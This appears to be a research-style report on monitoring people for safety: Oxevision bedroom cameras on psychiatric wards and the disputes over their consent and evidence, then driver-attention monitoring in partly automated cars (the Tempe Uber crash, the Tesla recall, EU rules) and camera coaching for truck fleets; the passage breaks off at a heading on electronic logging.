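| Outcome | Wards with cameras | Reported reduction | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Two acute wards | 44% | 13% |
| Bedroom falls at night | Two wards for older adults | 48% | 16% |
| Assaults | One intensive care unit | 26% | −18% (an increase) |
| Rapid tranquillisation | One intensive care unit | 40% | 10% |

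Rapid tranquillisation, in which staff give a sedative to calm someone quickly, is the closest of these measures to physical restraint. The possible benefits are large. On a 16-bed ward at 90% occupancy, a 44% reduction in self-harm would mean about 27 incidents a year instead of 49. But the self-harm study had only two comparison wards and did not assign wards at random. It also counted only incidents in bedrooms, so it could not show whether some patients harmed themselves elsewhere instead.

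Across all the technologies, Griffiths and colleagues judged the evidence on self-harm, violence and cost to be inconsistent or weak, and patients' views to be mixed. They concluded there was not enough evidence that surveillance achieves its aims. *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Oxevision, links to a paper about a meta-analysis that found no statistically significant association between Oxevision and four of five measures of patient safety, though this doesn't rule out a benefit.

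None of the nine Oxevision studies was designed to measure what share of dangerous incidents raised an alert. The Japanese fall study could measure this because researchers watched all the video, which would be much harder to justify on a psychiatric ward.

### The argument over Broadmoor

Dewa and colleagues interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff. Most patients preferred the camera to physical checks, and most accepted it as long as it protected their health and respected their privacy. Some felt safer because someone would step in if they became ill, and one wanted sensors in the bathroom too. Others slept under the covers or undressed in the bathroom to avoid the camera, and one worried that staff had seen him pray. Some patients, especially new arrivals, had blocked the camera with wet tissues. Hiding in these ways probably also makes patients harder to monitor.

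The patients' acceptance may partly be resignation. They had been in the hospital for nearly three years on average, and none were on an admission ward. Those who complained tended to have arrived more recently. Many felt that nothing they said would get the system removed. The study also left out patients who lacked the capacity to consent to an interview.

Several people described a patient who had died in a room with Oxevision. Another patient thought the man had been in a blind spot. The system had apparently failed to bring help in time, but a member of staff said it had helped the investigation establish roughly when he died.

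In *Surveillance is not safety*, Porter and Edwards write as survivors of mental health services. They welcome the research but say it omits significant information about Oxevision's safety and legality. Their strongest point is that staff, as described in the research, misrepresented how the camera works when they reassured patients that it does not record them all the time. If they are right, patients who relied on that reassurance did not give informed consent.

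In *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) reply that they had to report what staff told them, and that they had called for better education about the camera. They also reject the charge that they never sought ethical approval. They used the Health Research Authority's decision tool, which classed the study as a service evaluation, not research. Their best argument is that patients had complained about being woken, so they suggested a pilot study of Oxevision with and without physical checks, not a plan to replace the checks.

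The reply answers the ethics complaint better than the consent complaint, because accurately reporting a false reassurance doesn't correct it. A pilot could show whether hospitals can safely reduce the checks. But it would also take a safeguard away from patients who cannot leave, on weak evidence that the camera can replace it.

### When being watched does harm

Fear of being watched can be a symptom of the illness that brought someone to hospital, and a camera in the bedroom can reinforce it. In an English study that Griffiths and colleagues reviewed, one patient feared that the camera would emit damaging rays and another that it would control them. In the BBC's *'Filming me sleep on ward made my mental health worse'*, a campaigner says that surveillance can revive the trauma of sexual or domestic abuse. Nell, a former patient, found the camera isolating because nobody came into the room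 to engage with her.

The health ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public healthcare in England, has recognised this kind of harm in the case of an Essex patient known as Miss B. She found the cameras frightening and said they had made her more unwell, Woodward reports in *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*. The ombudsman partly upheld her complaint, and in March 2026 the trust was told to pay compensation.

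Blurring the video does little to prevent this harm, because it comes from the patient's belief that someone may be watching. A hospital manager interviewed for *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings* (Gooding et al., 2026) suggested showing staff only a pixelated body. That could spare patients embarrassment, but it would probably not reassure someone who is afraid of the camera itself. Some participants rejected the idea of trading privacy, dignity and trust for safety.

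Door checks are also a form of watching, and a few Broadmoor patients found the camera comforting. In its open letter, NSUN accepts that surveillance may sometimes be the least restrictive option if the patient gives informed consent, but it objects to systems that hospitals install in every bedroom.

### When staff rely on the alert

Campaigners have told the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of more than 2,000 mental health patients in Essex, that staff rely on the cameras instead of checking in person, and that some patients have died as a result. Williamson links Oxevision to at least four deaths. A death in a monitored room doesn't prove that the camera contributed, because patients also die on wards without cameras. In Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?*, a trust says that three people lost their jobs after a death in March 2023 and that the technology was never designed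 to replace staff care. Patient Safety Learning, which campaigns for safer healthcare, reports the manufacturer's view that the system plays a critical role in preventing harm.

Relying on alerts can hurt some patients even if it helps on average. Suppose that staff check every 15 minutes, and that a camera alerts them at once to 80% of emergencies. The other 20% wait an average of 7.5 minutes for the next check, so the average delay overall is 1.5 minutes. If staff trust the camera and check only once an hour, the average delay is six minutes, still less than the 7.5 minutes without a camera. But the patients whose emergencies the camera misses now wait 30 minutes on average, four times as long as before. The calculation assumes that staff respond to every alert, which they may not do when many alerts are only about someone in the bathroom.

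### Consent on a locked ward

Trusts have taken very different positions on consent. The table combines Stop Oxevision's account of the Essex trust with evidence in the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026).

| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Default and consent |
|---|---|---|
| Essex Partnership | Wards | Off unless the patient gives informed consent, a rule adopted after Miss B's case |
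| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Off until the patient consents, but staff may override a patient who lacks capacity |
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and places of safety, after removal from most wards | On |
| East London | Seclusion areas only | Staff do not always seek consent, and patients cannot opt out without clinicians' agreement |
| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since October 2022 | Staff did not seek consent while it was in use |

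Seclusion means confining a patient alone, away from the rest of the ward. Places of safety are rooms for people the police bring in for assessment. Patients in these rooms have the least power to refuse monitoring, but staff also gain the most there from taking a pulse without going in. The East London trust argues that asking for consent every time could delay monitoring and increase distress. Oxford Health's stricter rule lets staff go ahead without consent in seclusion only if the patient lacks capacity, the clinical team agrees, and the patient either is refusing physical checks or poses a significant risk to others.

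In July 2025 an internal review at the North East London trust recommended removing Oxevision from all bedrooms. The reviewers found too little evidence that it worked, and little evidence that patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. Oxford Health has expanded its use of Oxevision, although it complained in its report on the first trial that the supplier needed to be more open.

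Keeping the camera off by default makes refusal easier, but a detained patient may still worry that refusing will affect decisions about leave or discharge. Patients also need to understand what they are agreeing to. In a German study of ordinary video surveillance, only 44% of patients understood at the time why staff were monitoring them. On the two acute wards in the self-harm study, where refusal kept the system off, 67% and 76% of patients consented. If other wards had similar rates, about a quarter to a third of patients would have the camera off, so staff would still need to check on them reliably in person.

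### The decision facing the Lampard Inquiry

NHS England, which oversees the health service, issued principles on digital monitoring in 2025. NSUN complains that the principles list the risks in detail but make only vague recommendations and never name Oxevision. Stop Oxevision went further in *Whose job is it anyway?* (October 2026) and accused regulators of inaction and incompetence.

In December 2025, lawyers for Stop Oxevision and others asked the inquiry to recommend that the Essex trust stop using Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked it to recommend suspending Oxevision across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. That month the inquiry was still due to decide whether to make interim recommendations. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could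 come within weeks* (2026) reports that the chair, Kate Lampard, had said she would make them for problems that might pose an urgent risk to patient safety. By that test, evidence that staff neglect checks because they trust the camera may carry more weight than flaws in how they obtain consent.

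## Watching the driver of a partly automated car

Drivers who trust a car's steering may stop watching the road, just as staff who trust a bedroom camera may look in on patients less often. Many new cars can keep to their lane and hold their distance from the car ahead, but they cannot deal with every hazard. The engineering body SAE International calls this *Level 2* on its scale of automation from 0 to 5. The driver has to watch the road all the time and take over when necessary, without being prompted. At *Level 3*, the car monitors the road in certain conditions, and the driver only has to be ready to take over when prompted.

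At Level 3, it may be enough to know that someone is awake in the driver's seat and could take over within a few seconds. Level 2 depends on the driver following the traffic, which no sensor can measure directly.

People find this kind of supervision hard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites research in which people were worse at noticing failures when the system rarely failed. Drivers may therefore supervise a car less well as it becomes more reliable. Distraction is also common in ordinary driving. The European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems* estimates that distracted road users cause between 10% and 30% of European crashes.

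A driver's consent to monitoring matters less than a care home resident's, because an inattentive driver can kill a pedestrian who did not agree to that risk, while a resident who refuses a fall sensor mainly risks their own health.

### Hands, head, eyes and eyelids

Carmakers infer attention from several signals, each with its own blind spot:

| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
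| Steering-wheel torque or touch | A hand is turning or touching the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Head pose | Which way the face points | Eyes that drop to a phone while the head stays still |
| Gaze | Which way the eyes point | A driver who faces the road while thinking about something else |
| Eyelid closure | Long blinks and closing eyes | A wide-awake driver who is reading a message |

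Torque reveals the least about the driver, since the sensor measures only the twisting force on the steering wheel. The other three signals usually require a camera pointed at the face. If sunglasses or poor light hide the eyes, the software may have to rely on head pose.

The signals also differ in speed. A gaze tracker can detect a single long glance within seconds. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time that the eyelids are at least 80% closed. Software has to calculate this over a minute or so, which is too slow to catch a driver who looks down at a phone. But a simple gaze rule may miss a driver who stares ahead while falling asleep.

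The clearest evidence that measuring steering-wheel torque can miss inattention comes from *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It examines 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all 11 crashes with detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of these 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine gave none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use.

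These figures show that a driver can pass a steering-wheel sensor's check right up to a collision. Software that receives only torque readings cannot determine whether that driver is watching the road. The figures are not detection rates, because investigators selected crashes and so left out every driver who looked up after an alert and avoided one.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo with an experimental driving system, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also designed the system to rely on the human operator, rather than brake hard, once a collision was unavoidable.

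A camera facing the operator filmed the whole trip. NTSB investigators found that she had spent almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving (34%) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her last downward glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin a response that could have prevented the crash.

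Uber had video evidence of this risk, but supervisors rarely reviewed it, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the company's rule against using phones. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's video before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. A second operator can tell the driver to put a phone away, and this requires no recording.

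The operator therefore lost her privacy for entire shifts, but the recording gave pedestrians almost no protection. A recording can prevent a crash only if a person or a machine acts on it before the crash happens. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's ineffective oversight among the contributing factors.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, each car had two operators again and a new camera system. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

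A chime that sounded after 3.5 seconds of looking down might not have saved the woman in Tempe. During the operator's final glance, it would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. By NTSB's braking figures, the car could have stopped in time only if full braking had begun by about two seconds before impact. That would have left the operator only about half a second to look up, understand the danger and brake, although later braking could still have reduced the force of the collision. The chime also would not have sounded during most of the operator's earlier glances. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash, and only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more.

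The chime would probably have helped more on the previous lap. It would have interrupted the 26.5-second glance about 23 minutes before the crash, and a supervisor who read the report promptly could have stopped the trip.

The Volvo also had a safeguard that needs no information about the driver, its built-in emergency braking, but Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the braking would have worked. Still, designers have less reason to monitor the driver when the car depends less on the driver's attention.

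### The Tesla recall

Unlike Uber, whose operator was a trained employee on a fixed route, Tesla sold Autopilot to the public. It checked that drivers were paying attention largely by measuring the torque they applied to the steering wheel. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal.

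For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and for less than two seconds in only eight. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it checked drivers' engagement weakly while letting them use the system very freely.

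On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering every US model with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update with five parts:

- an option to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, intended to reduce confusion about which functions are active
- stricter attention checks when a car using Autopilot off the highway approaches traffic controls
- closer monitoring just after a driver switches on Autopilot
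- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has repeatedly forced out of Autopilot
- larger and higher warnings on the screens of two models

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was enough. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. That count cannot show whether the update worked, because some crashes would be expected among about two million cars even after a large improvement. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, from which it could calculate crash rates.

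When NHTSA tested the cars with the cabin camera obscured, testers could not identify any difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. A driver who covers the lens, whether for privacy or to use a phone, may get no earlier warning than before the recall. The test does not show how well the update works when the camera has a clear view. NHTSA was also concerned that the single-pull option was not the default on cars already on the road, and that drivers could change the setting while driving.

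NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by January 2026. This shows that Tesla delivered the software, but not whether drivers now pay more attention. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA moved a separate investigation of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

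*Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators decided steering-wheel torque cannot reliably establish whether a driver is looking at the road. Tesla agreed to add camera monitoring through a software update. In 2021, amid concern about how carmakers handled data, the company had said that it had not activated the cabin cameras in its Chinese cars. Leaving the cameras off gave drivers more privacy but weakened the check on their attention.

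A camera doesn't guarantee that the driver is watching the road either. Hilotin describes reports that some Chinese drivers put plastic doll heads near the rear-view mirror so that the software would detect a face looking forward. Using torque and gaze together makes cheating harder, because the driver has to fool both sensors.

### Europe's closed-loop rule

The European Union requires new cars to monitor the driver and forbids carmakers to keep the data. Regulation 2019/2144 covers two warning systems, one for drowsiness and one for distraction. Its consolidated text (European Union, 2022) says the drowsiness warning assesses alertness "through vehicle systems analysis", so it can use steering behaviour instead of a picture of the face. The distraction warning deals with the driver's visual attention. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's explanatory notes (2021) and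 its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023).

| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Newly approved vehicle types | From 6 July 2022 | From 7 July 2024 |
| All new vehicles | From 7 July 2024 | From 7 July 2026 |
| Rule on identifying people | Must work without biometric information, including facial recognition | May use a camera but must not identify the driver |

The requirements also apply to vans, buses and trucks. Under Article 6 of the regulation, neither system may continuously record or retain data beyond what it needs for its purpose inside a *closed loop*, which runs from the sensor to the warning without leaving the vehicle. Third parties may never have access to the data, and the system must delete it immediately after processing. Immediate deletion would leave a carmaker nothing to collect, even if it argued that it was not a third party.

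The closed-loop rule applies only to the two warning systems, not to cabin cameras in general. If a carmaker uses the same camera for video calls or to detect theft, the rule does not cover those functions, but the General Data Protection Regulation still does.

Two delegated acts, in which the Commission fills in the technical detail, define "drowsy" and "distracted" in terms that a laboratory can test. The distraction system must warn a driver who keeps looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. In 3.5 seconds, a car travels almost 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h. A shorter limit would give earlier warnings, but it would also warn more drivers who were only adjusting the heating.

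Drowsiness has no equally visible sign, so the drowsiness test relies on volunteers rating their own sleepiness. They use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), and the system has to warn at level 8 or above. Because the ratings come from volunteers, the carmaker needs no recordings of its customers, but self-reports measure drowsiness only roughly.

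Detecting drowsiness from steering intrudes relatively little on a driver's privacy, but it has a serious weakness in a partly automated car. When the car steers itself, the software makes the small corrections that would otherwise reveal a tired driver, so the method loses its signal when the driver has least to do.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, gives manufacturers a reason to go beyond the legal minimum. Its 2026 scheme gives cars separate scores for safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. Driver monitoring counts towards the safe driving score. The tests include repeated short glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, which a limit on single glances would miss. The Tempe operator looked down for 34% of the time, or about 10 seconds in every 30 on average. A system that passed this test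 would probably have warned her repeatedly during the trip.

### What immediate deletion costs

As with other limits on retention, the cost falls on people who want to know later whether the system worked.

The Tempe investigation gives some idea of what they would lose. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. Investigators could therefore have challenged her account without the cabin video, which could not have shown her phone anyway. But without the video they could not have counted her glances or shown that she had been looking down for a third of the trip. Those facts were the strongest evidence that Uber could have discovered the problem before anyone died.

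Much of the Tesla evidence would also be available under a ban on keeping pictures of the driver. Investigators needed video of the road to estimate how long a hazard had been visible, and stored records of hands on the wheel and of alerts to show that drivers had satisfied the attention checks. If the car had deleted those records immediately, NHTSA would have known that the drivers failed to react, but not that the monitoring had failed to detect it.

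Even when cars store data, investigators may not get good evidence. NHTSA found that Tesla received automatic reports mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only when the car had a mobile connection and a working antenna. Just 18% of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag. Investigators also lacked the data to estimate visibility for 34 of the 143 frontal crashes they studied in detail.

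Counts of warnings are cheaper to collect and less intrusive, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly figures by model. But they are hard to interpret. If warnings double after a software update, the new version may be catching more distracted drivers, or it may be wrongly warning more drivers who are paying attention. Finding out which requires an independent record of where drivers were looking, just as the Japanese care home needed video to discover which falls its detector had missed.

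Neither the Tempe report nor NHTSA's Tesla documents compare a system that deletes its data with an otherwise identical one that keeps it. They show which facts an investigator would lose if the data were deleted, but not how many crashes better evidence would prevent. The benefit to drivers of deleting the data is just as hard to quantify.

A design between the two extremes could save a short record only if the car crashed. For example, the car could label the driver's gaze as "road", "down" or "closed" ten times a second and overwrite the labels after 30 seconds unless a collision occurred. Investigators would have 300 labels and no pictures. The labels would have covered the Tempe operator's last glance, though not the much longer one on the previous lap. The EU already requires new cars to carry an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking around the moment of a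 collision. Adding gaze labels to it would probably require a change to the deletion rule.

### Impaired drivers in the United States

Under Section 24220 of the US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, NHTSA must require new passenger vehicles to have technology that can prevent or limit driving by an impaired person. The technology may monitor how the person drives, measure their blood alcohol level, or do both. It has to work passively, so the driver does not have to blow into a tube.

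An alcohol sensor in the cabin or on the start button could detect a drunk driver while revealing much less than a camera. But it would miss drivers impaired by other drugs or lack of sleep, and a sensor that samples the air has to distinguish the driver's breath from a passenger's. Monitoring how a person drives can detect more kinds of impairment, but only once the car is moving.

The law required a final rule by November 2024. In January 2024, NHTSA was still asking for comments on which technology could work, and it missed the deadline. Carmakers get at least two years to comply after a final rule, so the law will not require the technology in new cars before 2028.

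False alarms partly explain why the task is so difficult. A mistaken distraction warning irritates a driver briefly, but a mistaken block can strand someone at night or delay a trip to hospital. If a system wrongly blocked one sober trip in 10,000, someone who drives four times a day would be blocked about once every seven years. In a country with 200 million such drivers, that would mean 80,000 wrongly blocked trips a day.

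Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and fear that the government could use it to track or stop drivers. In November 2023, the House of Representatives voted down an attempt to block funding for the rule. The statute does not provide for remote control or police access. It also has no rules on who may see the data or how long anyone may keep it, so a lasting record is a more plausible worry than a remote switch. A log of failed alcohol checks could interest police, insurers, employers or a former spouse in a custody dispute.

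Europe's closed-loop rule would address much of this objection, because a current yes-or-no result is enough to determine whether the car should start. But if the car wrongly refused to start for a sober driver, that driver would have no record to prove the mistake once the system had deleted its measurement.

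## Monitoring truck drivers and warehouse workers

A closed-loop warning in a car reaches only the driver. An employer with its own camera can also show the recording to a supervisor, who may coach the driver, send a replacement or start disciplinary proceedings. Employers have a serious reason to monitor driving, because vehicle crashes are the leading cause of death at work in the United States. *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, a summary by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), reports that 1,270 American workers died in road incidents at work in 2019.

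Employees are less able than car owners to refuse monitoring, because the organisation that monitors them also sets their hours and pay. A design that protects drivers' privacy would show warnings only to the driver. This would be enough only if those warnings made people drive more safely.

### Lights for the driver, video for the supervisor

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) compared warning lights for the driver with the same lights plus coaching by a supervisor. The experiment ran from April 2012 to July 2014 in 315 vehicles at two companies. One delivered goods to convenience stores, and the other sent technicians to oil and gas sites. Each vehicle had one camera facing the road and one facing the driver. When a sensor registered a sudden manoeuvre such as hard braking, the monitoring system saved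 30 seconds of video and sound, starting 15 seconds before the manoeuvre.

A small light near the mirror stayed green during smooth driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. Supervisors received no summary of these warnings. In the coaching periods, supervisors watched clips of risky driving privately with the driver and discussed safer habits. They held at least one session with 88% of the drivers who had a serious clip.

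The researchers divided the companies' 20 sites into three groups, at random for the oil and gas company but not for the delivery company. After a baseline period, the first group had lights alone and then lights with coaching, and the second had them in the opposite order. The third group was the control. In the final period, nobody had lights or coaching.

Reviewers at the camera supplier measured the effect by scoring one randomly chosen clip per vehicle per day in every group and period. The table shows how many of the usable clips contained serious risky driving, which could be a single dangerous act, such as texting, or several lesser faults at once.

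| Group and period | Clips | Serious risky driving | No seat belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback groups, baseline | 5,981 | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Lights only, before any coaching | 8,978 | 7.5% | 19.4% |
| Lights and coaching | 17,059 | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Lights only, after coaching | 7,439 | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| Feedback groups, final period | 6,416 | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| Control group, baseline | 2,321 | 12.6% | 31.2% |
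| Control group, middle periods | 10,237 | 9.8% | 40.1% |
| Control group, final period | 1,287 | 10.6% | 25.3% |

Risky driving also became less common in the control group, so the researchers compared how far its odds (the number of clips with risky driving divided by the number without) fell in each group. After allowing for each group's baseline, the odds with coaching were 48% lower than in the control group (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82) and 39% lower than with lights alone (0.61, 0.43 to 0.86). Lights alone did not differ reliably from no feedback (0.86, 0.51 to 1.43). That last interval includes a large benefit, so NIOSH overstates the result when it says that risky driving did not decline with in-vehicle feedback alone.

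The size of the coaching effect is also uncertain. Adding up the published counts gives an odds ratio of about 0.72 relative to the control group, a much smaller effect than the 0.52 from the statistical model, which estimates each group's change separately.

The lights-only periods tested private feedback, but the monitoring itself was not private. The cameras kept recording, the supplier's staff watched the clips, and supervisors could request a clip if they thought it necessary. The experiment therefore did not test how people drive when nobody else can see the recording.

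The comparison was also biased against the lights, which responded only to sudden manoeuvres, while the reviewers also counted phone use and other behaviour. A driver who texted while driving smoothly saw a green light. Bell and colleagues suggest that the lights might do better if sudden manoeuvres were the only outcome measured.

We also do not know which part of the coaching worked. Drivers may have responded to seeing themselves on video, to the advice or to the fear of consequences, and the researchers did not know whether the companies rewarded or punished anyone. A supervisor might achieve as much with a weekly list of events, without watching anyone's face.

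The improvement in serious risky driving lasted about three months after the lights and coaching stopped. Fleets might therefore need supervisors to watch video for only a few months at a time, although the cameras in the experiment never stopped recording. In the final period, however, the gain in seat belt use no longer differed reliably from the control group's.

### How much needs a picture of the driver

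Much of the dangerous behaviour in the experiment could be detected without filming the driver. Among the faults in the most serious clips, 36% were unsafe stops, such as driving through a stop sign, 20% were unfastened seat belts and 9% were speeding. A road-facing camera, a buckle sensor and satellite positioning could in principle detect these faults, which made up almost two-thirds of the total. Distraction, hand-held phones and fatigue accounted for another 30%, and detecting them usually requires a view of the driver.

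The buckle sensor is easy to cheat, like the torque sensor in a steering wheel. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier study of ambulance crews in which drivers may have fastened the belt behind their backs.

Cameras can also miss risky behavior. In 16% of the sampled clips, something blocked one of the views or a camera pointed the wrong way. Drivers can learn to "drive softer" to avoid triggering a recording while they keep using the phone. The results exclude collisions because the supplier, concerned about liability, did not score them. Fewer risky clips probably mean fewer crashes, but the experiment cannot show how many fewer.

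### Other coaching studies

In an earlier study of long-haul trucks, summarised by Bell and colleagues, Hickman and Hanowski (2011) also found that risky driving fell, by 37% at one carrier and 52% at another. The drivers' feedback lights and video-based coaching started at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. It lasted 17 weeks and had no control group.

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute later followed 354 drivers in seven fleets. Truck Drivers US's *How Effective Are In-Cab Monitoring and Coaching Systems?* reports that high-severity events fell by 64% in one fleet and 37% in another. Andrew Miller, a research associate at the institute, told Claims Journal that monitoring systems "weren't necessarily effective on their own" and that behaviour changed once there was some accountability.

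In the Virginia Tech study, coaching worked better when it took place within a week of the event. A fleet that coaches promptly has little use for old clips, so it could delete most of them after a week or two and keep only those that show a collision or that a driver disputes.

### Alarms for tired drivers

Drowsiness alarms are a better test of private feedback, because they respond to the same behaviour that researchers count. Researchers at two Australian universities and a sleep institute ran a randomised trial with fleet drivers. Motoring clubs paid for the research, according to the Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles*, so it did not depend on manufacturers' money.

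One of the devices, Guardian, uses a camera to detect closing eyelids. *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, reports that Guardian's alarms were linked to 55% fewer fatigue events, 48% less hard braking and 34% less hard cornering. Alarms from another device, Optalert, cut critical drowsiness events by more than half, and drivers who used it chose to nap more often. Lane departure warnings brought no improvement.

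An alarm can evidently help a driver without coaching if it detects the right hazard and the driver can respond. The trial compared alarms with no alarms, so it does not show what coaching from an employer could add.

Between 2011 and 2015, a large Australian freight company used eyelid-tracking cameras to monitor drivers for fatigue. At first the cameras detected fatigue silently. Later they warned the driver with a sound and a vibrating seat. In the last stage, the supplier's analysts also alerted the company after checking a three-second video of the driver. Based on the company's records and allowing for hours driven, alarms alone cut the rate of fatigue events by an estimated 66% compared with silent detection, and alarms with reports to the company cut it by 94%.

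The stages did not come in random order, so other changes in how the company managed drivers may explain part of the difference. Still, a driver with a deadline may keep driving after an alarm, however loud, while a dispatcher can move the deadline or send someone else. To do this, the dispatcher needs only a message that the driver is too tired to continue, not a stored video.

A test before the shift reveals even less about the driver. NRMA describes a three-minute reaction test on a tablet. Failing it was associated with about nine more lane deviations on the next drive and up to 24 more near-crash events. The test needs no camera, but it can't detect that a driver becomes tired eight hours later. It also puts pressure on drivers who would lose a day's pay if they failed.

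Less intrusive or cheaper sensors did not always work. A steering wheel that measured the driver's heartbeat lost so much data when drivers moved their hands that it raised no heart-rate alarms, even though some drivers were impaired. A camera system built into a Subaru detected only about 10% of severe impairment events, with a false alarm rate of 33%.

Drivers who used Guardian worried less about privacy than they had expected to, but found the system more of a hindrance. In interviews for *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, a study of truck driver fatigue, 33 participants discussed electronic monitors and none mentioned privacy concerns. This is weak evidence that they accept monitoring, since people may not raise a worry unless asked.

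### Cameras that recognise phones

Newer cameras use AI to recognise phone use, drowsiness and missing seat belts as they happen, so they can warn drivers about behaviour that did not trigger the lights in the NIOSH experiment. Lockridge (2025) reports in *Dual-Facing Dashcams Gain Traction in 2025 Safety Survey* that cameras facing both the road and the driver are among the fastest-growing safety technologies in trucking, although many fleets had hesitated to install them because drivers objected.

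The most impressive figures come from companies that sell the cameras. In Trucknews' *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams*, the supplier Samsara reports that crashes fell by 73% over 30 months in fleets that combined cameras, alerts and coaching. Fleets that make this effort may also have improved their training or hiring, which would reduce crashes.

Independent researchers have tested the alerts more than their effect on safety. For *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025), the Virginia Tech institute measured how often and how quickly a Nauto system gave alerts as the team performed six risky behaviours in a heavy truck and five manoeuvres in a lighter vehicle. The sponsor chose the tasks. This kind of test can show whether an alarm sounds when someone holds a phone, but not whether drivers on a real route put the phone down.

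The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organisation, is studying what changes after carriers introduce driver-facing cameras. Truck Driver News' *Driver Facing Cameras Are Focus of New ATRI Research* says that data collection would run until 24 July 2026 and that the institute wanted carriers with cameras across their whole fleets. ATRI's *Driver Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) asks for data from the last full year before a carrier introduced the cameras, to compare with a later period. This selection leaves out carriers that tried cameras and gave them up. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the cameras' effect from other changes unless it includes similar carriers that never had them.

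Managers' experience suggests why results might vary. Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, drew on interviews with 25 managers and follow-up comments from drivers. They conclude that the technology helps when managers use it for constructive feedback and coaching. Drivers may avoid systems that they find intrusive, start to ignore constant alerts, or rely on the technology so much that they pay less attention. The interviews do not show how common these problems are.

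Some suppliers offer a compromise between a private alarm and full access for managers. Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching* describes Geotab cameras that analyse behaviour in the truck, alert the driver directly and flag more serious events for managers. A driver who glances at a phone once could correct the mistake without a meeting with a manager. The driver's privacy depends on who sets the threshold for a serious event and whether the employer can lower it later.

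### The electronic logging mandate

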